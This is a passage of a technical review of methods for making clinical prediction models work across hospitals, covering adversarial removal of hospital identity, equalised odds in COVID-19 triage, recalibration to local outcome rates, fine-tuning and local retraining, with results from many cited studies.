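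The network predicted a heart attack for 52% of the hospital clips and 14% of the robot clips, so its predictions still revealed something about where a clip came from. Guessing "hospital" whenever it predicted a heart attack would be right for 52% of hospital clips and 86% of robot clips, a balanced accuracy of 69%. If Soe and colleagues measured the adversary on a similar mix of patients, it missed information contained in the network's prediction alone. Matching only healthy patients with healthy patients avoids the conflict, and that version did better in both places.

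The remaining errors suggest that image quality was a problem as well as the representation. After adaptation, specificity reached 100% for two of the three standard views of the heart, but for the third, which shows all four chambers, it rose only from 60.0% to 70.9% in the better version. Cardiologists judged 60% of the robot's frames good enough for diagnosis, against 95% of the hospital's, and training cannot recover details that a frame does not show.

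### Lung nodules at three hospitals

*Parameter-Efficient LoRA-GRL Adaptation for Cross-Center Classification* (Qasrawi, AbuGhoush and colleagues, 2026) tested an adversary on CT scans from 264 patients at three Palestinian hospitals. The researchers kept a pretrained network fixed and trained a small set of added weights, with and without the adversary. The test patients came from the same three hospitals as the training patients, despite the "cross-center" in the title, so the results don't measure accuracy at a new hospital.

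The AUROC for distinguishing malignant from normal cases was 0.9715 without the adversary and 0.9869 with the full method, but the difference was not statistically significant. The adversary accounted for half of the gain, raising the AUROC to 0.9792. The rest came from penalizing large weights and sharpening image contrast.

On a smaller subset of patients, the adversary did not help. Training only the added weights gave an AUROC of 0.925 without the adversary and 0.921 with it. When Qasrawi and colleagues trained the whole network instead, the AUROC was 0.953 without an adversary and 0.917 with one. It also fell as they gave the adversary more weight, from 0.947 at a weight of 0.1 to 0.913 at 0.5 and 0.876 at 1. The differences between methods on this subset were not significant either, but a strong adversary did not score higher in any comparison.

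The mix of patients may explain the decline. Among the normal and malignant cases, 48% were malignant at one hospital, 53% at another and 73% at the third. A model fully invariant to hospital would misclassify at least 11% of these patients. The published model misclassified 7%, so it must have retained some information about the hospital. Qasrawi and colleagues did not test whether the hospital could be predicted from the model's features, but they acknowledge that hospital and diagnosis are linked in their data and that the adversary cannot cleanly separate scanner effects from signs of disease.

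Results were more even across hospitals with the adversary. The AUROC for malignant cases differed by 0.076 between the best and worst hospital without it, and by only 0.001 with the full method. One of the three hospitals contributed only 18 malignant and 16 normal cases, so a few patients could account for much of the 0.076 difference.

The high internal accuracy on these scans may also come partly from features other than the nodules. The network received three perpendicular slices through one automatically chosen point in each scan. For a quarter of the patients with benign nodules, the horizontal slice lay outside the range that radiologists had marked as showing the nodule, yet the AUROC for separating benign cases from normal ones was 0.97. The other two slices may have included some of the missed nodules, but the network may also have learned other differences between the two groups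 of scans. A test at a fourth hospital could show whether those differences exist elsewhere.

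## Tests inside the training hospitals

Qasrawi and colleagues tested their adversary on new patients from the same three hospitals that supplied the training scans. Other researchers have done the same with much larger datasets. These tests measure how much accuracy the model loses at the known hospitals and whether its errors become more evenly spread among them, but not how accurate it would be at a new hospital. Zhang and Li's average internal AUROC does not show whether errors became more evenly spread.

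### Equal error rates at four hospital groups

Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, trained networks to recognise COVID-19 from the vital signs and routine blood tests of patients arriving at four English hospital groups, in Oxford, Portsmouth, Birmingham and Bedfordshire. They pooled the visits from all four groups and randomly assigned 150,304 to training and 37,577 to testing, so every group contributed to both sets.

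They aimed for equalised odds, a fairness condition that requires a classifier to have the same sensitivity (the share of infected patients it flags) and the same false-positive rate (the share of uninfected patients it flags) at every hospital. Suppose a model flagged 19% of uninfected patients in Oxford and 29% in Portsmouth. Staff send flagged patients to an area for suspected cases, so an uninfected patient would be about one and a half times as likely to be sent there in Portsmouth as in Oxford. Equalised odds rules out this difference but allows infection rates to differ between hospitals.

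To push the network towards this condition, the researchers gave the adversary each patient's predicted probability and true outcome and trained it to guess the hospital. If the prediction doesn't help the adversary guess the hospital once it has the outcome, error rates are equal across hospitals at every threshold. The class-conditional adversary described earlier receives the whole representation, but this one receives only the final prediction from the network, so the inner layers can still encode the hospital. The researchers judged success by error rates and did not report a site probe.

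They also changed the usual objective. With L_P for the prediction loss, L_A for the adversary's loss and α for the penalty weight, the predictor minimises

L_P + L_P / L_A − α L_A

The middle term is new. When the adversary identifies hospitals almost perfectly, L_A is close to zero and the term is very large, so training strongly pushes the predictor to make the hospital harder to guess. This helps with the weak gradients that Ganin and colleagues warned about. It probably helped little here, because an adversary using only each group's share of the patients would have a loss of about 0.74, and two numbers per patient are unlikely to reduce that much. At that loss, the new term mainly raises the weight on prediction from 1 to about 2.4.

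| | Ordinary network | With the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.905 | 0.902 |
| Sensitivity | 0.876 | 0.878 |
| Specificity | 0.760 | 0.758 |
| Spread of sensitivity between hospital groups | 0.0200 | 0.0173 |
| Spread of false-positive rate between hospital groups | 0.0529 | 0.0480 |

Accuracy, measured by AUROC, fell by 0.003, much less than the uncertainty in either figure (about ±0.013). The spread is the standard deviation of the four groups' rates, which is zero under equalised odds. It narrowed by about 14% for sensitivity and 9% for the false-positive rate.

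The narrower spread of sensitivity could easily be chance. Bedfordshire supplied only 247 test patients, of whom about 30 had COVID-19, so one more missed case there lowers its sensitivity by more than three percentage points. Even if the true sensitivity were identical everywhere, groups of these sizes would typically show a spread of about 0.03, which is larger than either figure in the table. The groups do differ in false-positive rates, where the spread of about 0.05 is too large to be chance, but changing the predictions for two or three of Bedfordshire's uninfected patients could account for the whole improvement. Yang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the spreads. They report that the adversary significantly changed the predicted probabilities, but with this many patients even a tiny shift would be statistically significant.

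Unequal group sizes may also have weakened the adversary. Oxford supplied 74% of the training data and Bedfordshire 0.6%. If the adversary's loss is an average over patients, as is usual, learning to recognise Bedfordshire patients barely lowers it, while the spread counts all four groups equally. The researchers point to this imbalance and expect balanced data to help.

Hospital group was also only weakly associated with infection in these data (Cramér's V of about 0.09), so a model that ignored it had little information to lose. Associations were similarly weak in the data where Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from invariance.

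The hospital label also partly indicates when a visit took place. About 61% of all visits were to Oxford before the pandemic, when nobody could have been infected. A network could therefore learn to classify patients who resemble Oxford's pre-pandemic patients as uninfected, and this would improve its test results because the test set contains the same mixture of visits.

The paper does test a network at other hospitals, but with an adversary that tried to identify the patient's ethnicity, not the hospital. The researchers trained this network on Oxford patients alone and tested it on the other three hospital groups. AUROC was unchanged in Bedfordshire and fell by 0.003 to 0.010 in Portsmouth and Birmingham. These results cannot show how hiding the hospital would affect accuracy.

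### Rewards in place of an adversary

In *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning*, the same group (Yang, Soltan and colleagues, 2023) then replaced the adversary with reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for its decisions. The network classifies one patient at a time. A correct answer brings a larger reward if the patient comes from a hospital group that is rare in the training data, and a wrong answer brings a larger penalty if the patient belongs to the rarer outcome class. A training episode ends when the network misses an infected patient, which cuts off any further reward. The method gives small hospitals more weight, much as rebalancing does, but does not hide hospital identity.

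The researchers excluded the pre-pandemic patients, which left 58,339 visits for training and tuning and 14,585 for testing. Oxford's share fell to about a third. They compared the method with an ordinary network, the earlier adversary and XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees. The weighted versions give more weight to patients from small hospital groups.

| | AUROC | Specificity | Spread of sensitivity | Spread of false-positive rate |
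|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.891 | 0.676 | 0.022 | 0.065 |
| Ordinary network, weighted | 0.894 | 0.686 | 0.033 | 0.055 |
| Adversary | 0.882 | 0.642 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
| Reinforcement learning, no hospital rewards | 0.855 | 0.553 | 0.035 | 0.063 |
| Reinforcement learning, hospital rewards | 0.879 | 0.622 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| XGBoost | 0.900 | 0.720 | 0.024 | 0.057 |
| XGBoost, weighted | 0.901 | 0.681 | 0.014 | 0.057 |

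Reinforcement learning with hospital rewards had the most even error rates across hospitals. The adversary narrowed the spread of false-positive rates by almost a third, a larger effect than in the first study, but left the spread of sensitivity at 0.022. The sensitivity column is again hard to interpret because Bedfordshire had only about 30 infected test patients, and chance could produce every value in the column.

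False-positive rates became more even across hospitals, but false alarms rose overall. At similar sensitivities, the adversarially trained network wrongly flagged 36% of uninfected patients, compared with 32% for the ordinary network and 28% for XGBoost. The reinforcement learning model wrongly flagged 38%. Equalised odds depends only on differences between hospitals, so a model can move closer to it by raising the false-positive rate where it was low. Because the average rose, at least one hospital group must have had a higher rate than before. The paper's main results do not give the rate for each group, so readers cannot tell which patients had more false alarms.

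### Adding a hospital in Vietnam

The four English groups are fairly similar. In a 2024 preprint, *Mitigating Machine Learning Bias Between High Income and Low-Middle Income Countries*, Yang, Clifton and colleagues added intensive care data from the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City. About 75% of its patients had COVID-19, compared with 4% to 12% in the English test cohorts. A marginally invariant model would perform very poorly here, because its error rates in Vietnam and Bedfordshire would total at least 62 percentage points. Requiring equalised odds instead would not impose this minimum.

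The Vietnamese hospital supplied 1,092 of the 42,385 training visits and 364 of the 33,095 test visits. The researchers used the 19 measurements that all five sites record. They compared the adversary and the reinforcement learning method with the simpler approach of leaving out the measurements that differed most between countries. They identified these with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two sets of values have the same distribution and 1 when they do not overlap. Respiratory rate and temperature scored between 0.64 and 0.80 for every pairing of the Vietnamese hospital with an English group, and everything else scored below 0.5.

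The researchers suggest practical reasons for both differences. Staff on a busy ward may not count a patient's breaths carefully unless the patient looks unwell, and the Vietnamese hospital takes temperatures in the armpit with non-digital thermometers.

| | AUROC, all five sites | AUROC, Vietnam | Spread of sensitivity | Spread of false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.866 | 0.723 | 0.075 | 0.246 |
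| Adversary | 0.852 | 0.757 | 0.074 | 0.227 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.858 | 0.781 | 0.056 | 0.204 |
| Network without temperature | 0.863 | 0.768 | 0.070 | 0.226 |
| Network without respiratory rate | 0.839 | 0.694 | 0.052 | 0.196 |
| Network without either | 0.837 | 0.677 | 0.053 | 0.186 |
| XGBoost | 0.876 | 0.836 | 0.086 | 0.264 |

The adversary raised the AUROC in Vietnam by 0.034, which was not quite significant (p = 0.072). It lowered the AUROC at all four English groups, from between 0.853 and 0.901 with the ordinary network to between 0.830 and 0.849 with the adversarial one. The group where the ordinary network did best lost at least 0.05, more than three times the overall fall of 0.014.

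Leaving out temperature worked slightly better than the adversary on every measure in the table. It lowered overall AUROC by only 0.003, probably because temperature added little to the other measurements. Respiratory rate was the most informative measurement, and dropping it made the error rates more even but lowered the AUROC both in Vietnam and overall. So a measurement that differs between hospitals is a good candidate for removal only if the model predicts nearly as well without it. When Zhang and colleagues planted a shortcut in patients' sex, dropping that variable similarly helped far more than changing the training method.

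Almost all the spread in false-positive rates comes from the gap between Vietnam and England. The ordinary network wrongly flagged 83% of uninfected patients in Vietnam, compared with about 24% across all the sites. If the four English groups were all at 24%, the spread would be about 0.24, close to the reported 0.246. The adversary reduced the rate in Vietnam to 77%, correctly clearing about five more of the roughly 90 uninfected patients there. One cause of the high rate in Vietnam may be the decision threshold, which the researchers set on validation data that were 69% from Oxford.

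XGBoost had the highest AUROC in Vietnam but the least even error rates of any model. It ranked the Vietnamese patients well but scored most of the uninfected ones above the shared threshold. Equalised odds, which measures how even the error rates are, depends on where that threshold falls among the patients' scores, while the AUROC does not. Yang and colleagues always included Vietnamese patients in their training data, so these figures don't measure how a model trained only in England would perform in Vietnam.

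### A larger loss with voice recordings

The COVID-19 studies found small average losses. A 2025 study by Kim and colleagues on detecting cognitive impairment from voice recordings found a larger one. Accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.90 when training made the model suppress information about the recording centre, according to a review by Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani (2026), *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*. Accuracy in identifying the centre fell from 0.96 to 0.64, which is hard to judge without the chance level for these centres.

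The reviewers regard the lower accuracy as a good sign because the model depended less on the centre and might transfer better. They would be right if one centre had recorded mostly patients and another mostly healthy people, so that recognising the microphone or room helped with the diagnosis. But accuracy would also fall if the training had removed real signs of impairment that happened to differ between centres. Only a test at a centre that supplied no training recordings could distinguish these explanations, and the review cites no such result for this study.

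### The best internal correction may not be the best external one

Developers who have several ways of correcting a model usually have to choose among them using data from their own hospitals. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), a different research group, used X-rays from other hospitals to test whether the method chosen this way still works well there. Their study concerns patients' age, sex and race rather than their hospital, but it includes two of the same methods, an ordinary adversary and a class-conditional one.

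The researchers trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes and six training methods. They measured fairness as the gap between groups in the error that matters most for screening, such as the share of sick patients the model misses. With ordinary training, the gap in detecting an enlarged heart was about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. GroupDRO and the adversary could close this gap while keeping a similar AUROC. On the Boston data, several methods produced models on the Pareto front, meaning that no other model was both fairer and more accurate.

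That success often did not carry over to other datasets. For each of 16 combinations of task and attribute, the researchers calculated the correlation between a model's fairness in Boston and its fairness elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five combinations and positive but weak in three more. It was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, but −0.50 for collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race. Models on the Pareto front in Boston were often not on it elsewhere.

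A network trained on the Stanford images to recognise X-rays with no abnormality had nearly the same false-positive rate for men and women at Stanford. A false positive in this task is a sick patient's X-ray classified as clear. At the new hospital, in Boston, the rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 points for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

The problem is probably worse for hospital identity. Every hospital has male and female patients, so a model has training data on both groups. But it has no training data from a new hospital, so equal error rates among the training hospitals do not constrain its error rate there.

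Internal AUROC was a better guide than internal fairness. It correlated strongly with external AUROC in every combination, so the models that ranked patients best in Boston tended to do so elsewhere. This does not support the idea that sacrificing internal accuracy improves external accuracy, although these models were trained to ignore demographic attributes, not the hospital.

When recognising X-rays with no abnormality, models with more equal error rates between groups also had larger differences in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 for age. Theory predicts this conflict between equal error rates and calibration when outcome rates differ between groups.

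One result from Yang and colleagues does favour removal. They used a probe to measure how much demographic information each frozen network contained, and the networks that contained less were often the fairest on external data. They recommend using this measure to choose a model when no external data are available. The equivalent for hospitals would be to choose the model with the lowest site-probe score, but their evidence is about fairness between patient groups, and they did not test whether such a rule would raise accuracy at a new hospital.

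## Adapting to each hospital instead of ignoring it

Invariance training makes most sense when a new hospital has no data available. If the hospital has records with known outcomes, developers can instead fit the model to that hospital. They can move the threshold above which the model flags a patient, adjust the predicted risks, continue training the network on local patients, or train a local model from scratch. The options later in this list correct more kinds of difference between hospitals but need more local data.

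### Reusing a COVID-19 model at four hospital groups

Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, studied emergency patients in Oxford, Portsmouth, Birmingham and Bedfordshire, the hospital groups whose records they also used for adversarial training. They trained a network at each group to detect COVID-19 from vital signs and blood tests, then tried it at the other three in three ways:

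- **Unchanged:** they kept the network and its threshold as they were.
- **Threshold reset:** they chose a new threshold at which the model flagged 85% of the infected patients in a local validation set.
- **Fine-tuned:** they continued training all the network's weights on half of the local training patients, then reset the threshold. They used small training steps to avoid erasing what the network had learned elsewhere.

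For each group, the table compares the average over the three imported models with a model trained only on that group's own patients.

| | Oxford | Portsmouth | Birmingham | Bedfordshire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, unchanged or threshold reset | 0.866 | 0.869 | 0.860 | 0.915 |
| AUROC, fine-tuned | 0.873 | 0.889 | 0.870 | 0.925 |
| AUROC, local model | 0.878 | 0.902 | 0.893 | 0.902 |
| Sensitivity, unchanged | 0.757 | 0.672 | 0.710 | 0.862 |
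| Sensitivity, threshold reset | 0.804 | 0.792 | 0.883 | 0.862 |
| Sensitivity, fine-tuned | 0.814 | 0.801 | 0.861 | 0.862 |

Fine-tuning gave the highest AUROC of the three at every group, but it was only 0.007 to 0.020 above the unchanged model's. At most groups it came close to the local model while using half as much local data. In Bedfordshire it scored higher than the local model, which had only 705 training patients, but the test set there had just 29 infected patients, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

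Resetting the threshold cannot change the AUROC, but it allowed the model to detect many more infected patients, though it also produced more false alarms. In Portsmouth, the model detected about 46 more of the 384 infected patients in the test set. Fine-tuning added little further sensitivity.

Yang and colleagues made a small local correction even to the "unchanged" models. They rescaled each measurement using the mean and spread at the hospital where they were testing, which cancels any constant difference between two laboratories' machines. Like ComBat, this needs no local outcomes. A model trained on all four groups together had a lower AUROC than the average imported model at three of them, possibly because the researchers rescaled its training data across all the groups at once but its test data group by group.

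### Correcting for the local outcome rate

Recalibration adjusts the predicted risks themselves, which matters when clinicians read the risk and not just an alert. Its simplest form corrects for a difference in outcome rates. Under Bayes' rule, a patient's odds are the general odds multiplied by a factor for the findings, so developers can divide out the general odds at the training hospital and multiply by the local ones. Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *ARMD-Predict*, use this correction for predictions of antibiotic resistance. They write it in terms of the logit, the logarithm of the odds:

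logit(local risk) = logit(model's risk) − logit(training rate) + logit(local rate)

In the earlier example of a shadow that multiplies the odds of pneumonia by five, a model trained at Mount Sinai gives a risk of 72%, or odds of 2.6. Dividing by Mount Sinai's general odds of 0.52 recovers the factor of five. Multiplying by the NIH's general odds of 0.012 gives odds of 0.06, or a risk of about 6%, which is correct there.

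The final step of a neural network usually multiplies each number in the representation by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the total to a risk. Recalibrating for the outcome rate changes only the constant, so the network still detects the shadow and gives it the same importance. Marginal invariance, by contrast, pushes the encoder to discard signs of disease when outcome rates differ between hospitals.

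The formula assumes that patients with the same outcome look the same at both hospitals. Class-conditional invariance tries to create this condition, so the two methods could work well together. The formula also assumes that the model starts from a single training rate, but a network that recognises its training hospitals has learned a different rate for each. If an image from a new hospital looks like Mount Sinai's, the network in effect starts from 34%, and subtracting the lower average rate of all the training hospitals leaves the risk too high. Removing hospital identity first could prevent this, though Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues did not test the combination.

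They tested the correction by training models on three American medical centres and applying them to the fourth. It reduced calibration error in 15 of 20 combinations of model and centre, and the average error over all 20 fell from 0.044 to 0.033. In the five combinations where the resistance rate differed from the training rate by at least three percentage points, the average error fell from 0.061 to 0.037. When they resampled the test patients to raise the resistance rate to 40%, the correction reduced the median error from 0.20 to 0.06. These results are somewhat optimistic because the correction used the actual resistance rate among the test patients, whereas a hospital would have to rely on past figures.

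The same study tried giving the model the hospital's name as an input, and the median AUROC changed by less than 0.001. But the study measured AUROC within each hospital, and correcting for a hospital's outcome rate cannot change that measure, so the test does not show whether the name made the predicted risks more accurate.

If the predicted risks are also too extreme or too cautious, changing the constant is not enough. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) gives the usual next step, logistic recalibration, which fits two numbers to local outcomes:

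logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(model's risk)

A slope b below 1 means that the model's predictions were too extreme, so the correction pulls them closer together. *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* shows why the slope matters. The model overestimated risk at two hospitals, and the researchers lowered only the constant. Afterwards, a standard test found no significant miscalibration at the hospital where the slope was already 1.00 (p = 0.31), but it still found miscalibration at the other, where the slope was 0.72 (p < 0.01).

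Neither correction helps when a finding means different things at different hospitals, as low oxygen settings did in Dresden and Boston. In such cases, *Learning from drops* recommends re-estimating the effects of the findings, which requires more local data because there are more numbers to estimate.

### How much local data a new model needs

Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, measured how much local data is needed to train a model that outperforms an imported one. They predicted sepsis six hours ahead in MIMIC-IV (Boston), HiRID (Switzerland) and eICU. They trained three kinds of network on one database and tested them on another, then trained the same networks on increasing shares of the second database's patients. The table gives the AUROC on Swiss patients.

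| Training data | Convolutional network | InceptionTime | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Boston training stays (imported model) | 0.676 | 0.647 | 0.655 |
| 5% of Swiss stays (about 1,200) | 0.567 | 0.634 | 0.650 |
| 10% (2,400) | 0.679 | 0.672 | 0.649 |
| 20% (4,800) | 0.675 | 0.677 | 0.674 |
| 50% (12,000) | 0.699 | 0.675 | 0.728 |
| 75% (18,000) | 0.750 | 0.721 | 0.719 |
| 100% (24,055) | 0.748 | 0.767 | 0.720 |

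With 5% of the Swiss data, which included about 76 patients with sepsis, the local convolutional network was much worse than the imported one. The two performed equally well at 10% and 20%, and the local network was better from 50% onwards. The other two kinds of network overtook the imported versions earlier, at 10% and 20%. The Swiss test set contained only 170 patients with sepsis, so differences of 0.02 could be due to chance.

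The other transfers gave similar results. With about 5,000 local stays to learn from, including 230 to 305 with sepsis, the local model scored higher in ten of twelve comparisons across all four pairs of databases and three kinds of network. The two exceptions were both convolutional networks tested on the Swiss data, and one was behind by only 0.001. In this task, a few hundred local sepsis cases were usually enough to match a model trained on tens of thousands of stays elsewhere.

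A hospital can also continue training an imported network on its own patients, which Tranchellini and colleagues tested. Updating all the weights, as in the COVID-19 study, ranked first when there were fewer than 8,000 local stays. With the convolutional network, it beat training from scratch at almost every data size. Updating only the last layers did consistently worse. This would be expected if hospitals differ in how they measure and record patients, because the earlier layers process the raw measurements.

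With 8,000 to 32,000 local stays, the best methods were CORAL and MMD, two of the invariance penalties that had done little for unseen hospitals. Here the researchers had outcomes from both hospitals and trained on both, adding the penalty to the prediction losses. The penalty therefore reduced differences between the original hospital and the one where the model would be used, and the local outcomes made it harder for the encoder to match patients with different outcomes. Sepsis rates were also similar, between 4.6% and 6.3%, so full invariance would make at most 1.7 percentage points of extra error unavoidable. Above 32,000 stays, pooling both databases gave the best AUROC on average. The study did not test an adversary or report calibration.

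At least one vendor, the hospital record software company Epic, has moved from a single model to local training. Its first sepsis model used the same coefficients at every hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUROCs for it from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83. The second version is trained on each hospital's own data, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, its AUROCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 on 227,091 hospital stays at four American health systems.

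Local training may not explain the improvement, because Epic also changed the model type and the definition of sepsis, and the two sets of figures come from different studies. Performance still varied widely between health systems, and most alerts were false, so each hospital still needs to check the model even after local training.

### Keeping features that vary between hospitals

Developers without data from the new hospital can still keep hospital-specific information. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (Diaz, Golland and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that outline organs or tumours in three-dimensional scans, and proves that a model using only invariant features has a performance ceiling.

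They divide the information in a scan into stable features, which imply the same answer at every hospital, and unstable features, whose relationship to the answer varies. They also assume that at each hospital the unstable features carry some information that the stable ones lack. Let H be the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach with a given set of features, and let I be the information that the unstable features add at a particular hospital. Then

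H(both kinds) = H(stable only) − I

The stable features predict the outcome in the same way at every hospital, so H(stable only) doesn't vary. Since I > 0 by assumption, the best predictor at each hospital uses both kinds of feature and has a lower loss than the best predictor that uses only the stable ones.

The ceiling shows how much accuracy invariance loses at a hospital that can supply outcomes. The proof does not show that a model using both kinds of feature will beat an invariant one at an unseen hospital. Suppose the stable features leave every patient with a 50% risk, which gives a loss of 0.69. At hospital A, half of the patients had a portable X-ray, and 80% of them are sick, compared with 20% of the others. Using the type of machine lowers the loss there to 0.50. At hospital B the pattern is reversed. A model trained at B would also reach 0.50, but the model from A would have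 a loss of 1.33 there, compared with 0.69 for a model that ignores the machine.

Diaz and colleagues' method, MaskGen, is designed to use unstable features without depending on them. A pretrained network, which they leave unchanged, computes features that are nearly the same whatever scanner produced the image. They give a second network both these features and the original scan, and randomly blank out some of the inputs at each training step. When the scan is missing, the second network has to rely on the stable features, so it cannot learn to ignore them as it might if the scan were always available. The method does not require hospital labels.

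They tested it on six datasets, only one of which has a shift purely between hospitals. In that dataset, the network outlines the prostate on MRI scans from hospitals that were not in the training data. The table gives the Dice score, which measures overlap with an expert's outline on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | All 49 training scans | Five training scans |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 83.0 | 27.8 |
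| GIN+IPA (randomly alters the scan's appearance) | 84.1 | 27.9 |
| MixUp (blends training scans) | 82.5 | 53.2 |
| MaskGen | 84.7 | 64.2 |

With all the training scans, MaskGen scored 1.7 points higher than pooled training, which already included strong random changes to the images. With five scans, it scored 36 points higher than pooled training and 11 higher than the next best method, although its overlap of 64 was still poor. The gains were larger when the type of scan changed. On blood vessels in the brain, MaskGen scored 47.8 and pooled training 24.6 when trained on CT and tested on MRI.

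How accurate the stable features can be without the scan depends on the pretrained network. On the prostate validation scans, the stable features alone scored 83.7, compared with 87.2 for the best combination with the scan. With features from a different pretrained network, the scores were 87.8 and 88.1, so adding the scan itself barely helped.

Diaz and colleagues compared MaskGen with methods that adapt to unlabelled scans from the new hospital, but not with an adversary, CORAL or IRM. One of the adaptation methods, Stable Feature Boosting, trains separate predictors on the two kinds of feature and adjusts them using the new scans. It scored 85.4 on the prostate dataset, above MaskGen, but did worse than MaskGen on the other five. Its lead on the prostate dataset is small, but it suggests that even unlabelled scans can be useful when the shift is between hospitals.

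### What local adaptation costs

The effort needed to collect local outcomes depends on the task. Deaths and virus test results are already in the record, and Tranchellini and colleagues identified sepsis by applying a fixed rule to routine data. Outlining the prostate, however, takes an expert's time for every scan. Even when outcomes are readily available, someone has to check the model. In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) note that about 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, and that a separate validation study at each would be prohibitively expensive.

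Small hospitals may also have too few patients to recalibrate a model. Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, studied a readmission model used at an urban medical centre and two smaller hospitals in Tennessee. They compared the number of patients available at each with the number that statistical guidelines require for recalibration.

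| | Patients required | Patients available |
|---|---|---|
| Urban centre | 14,224 | 42,303 |
| Smaller hospital 1 | 16,461 | 3,187 |
| Smaller hospital 2 | 15,299 | 905 |

Recalibrating on the smaller hospitals' own patients brought the predictions closer to the ideal on average, but made the results less consistent. Combining all three hospitals' data hardly helped, because the urban centre supplied 88% to 97% of the patients. Duplicating local patients' records until the sample was large enough worked at the first smaller hospital but not at the second. In a separate simulation on eICU data, artificial patients generated by neural networks improved calibration the most. Artificial patients can enlarge a sample, but all their information about the local hospital comes from the few real patients there.

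A small hospital can still correct for its outcome rate, because it only has to estimate one number. If 15% of 905 patients return to hospital, the standard error of that rate is about 1.2 percentage points. The correction is harder when the outcome is rare. At a rate of 3%, about one in 20 samples of 100 patients contains nobody with the outcome. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) simulates recalibration with 100 or 500 local patients and counts a sample as a failure if every patient in it has the same outcome.

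A model fitted to one hospital can also learn that hospital's shortcuts and fail when practice changes. The local oracle learned such a shortcut in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with a planted flag. When Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues trained on earlier patients and tested on later ones, the AUROC was about 0.04 lower than with a random split. That drop is at least twice the gain from fine-tuning at any of the English hospital groups, but changes in the bacteria and the patients, as well as in practice, may explain it.

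Diaz and colleagues provide more direct evidence that further training can undo robustness. After ordinary fine-tuning, their stable pretrained network scored 17.3 on brain vessels in a different kind of scan, lower than pooled training from scratch. On the prostate scans, where only the hospital changed, it scored 84.2, close to MaskGen's 84.7. So the loss of robustness may be small between similar hospitals but large after a major change, such as a switch from CT to MRI.

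Even recalibration can make a model less accurate if the hospital later changes its practices. In an example from Swaminathan and colleagues, hospital B grades tumours differently from hospital A, so a model from A gives the wrong risks at B. If B recalibrates the model and then adopts A's grading method, the recalibrated model will be wrong, although the original would have been right. They recommend finding out why a model is miscalibrated before adjusting it. Their review of past cases includes a prostate cancer model built on a trial that recorded any family history of the disease. Clinical records often mention family history only when a relative's cancer was serious, so a recorded family history implies a higher risk there than in the trial. Developers who know this can correct for it at every hospital that keeps records in the same way, without collecting new outcomes at each.
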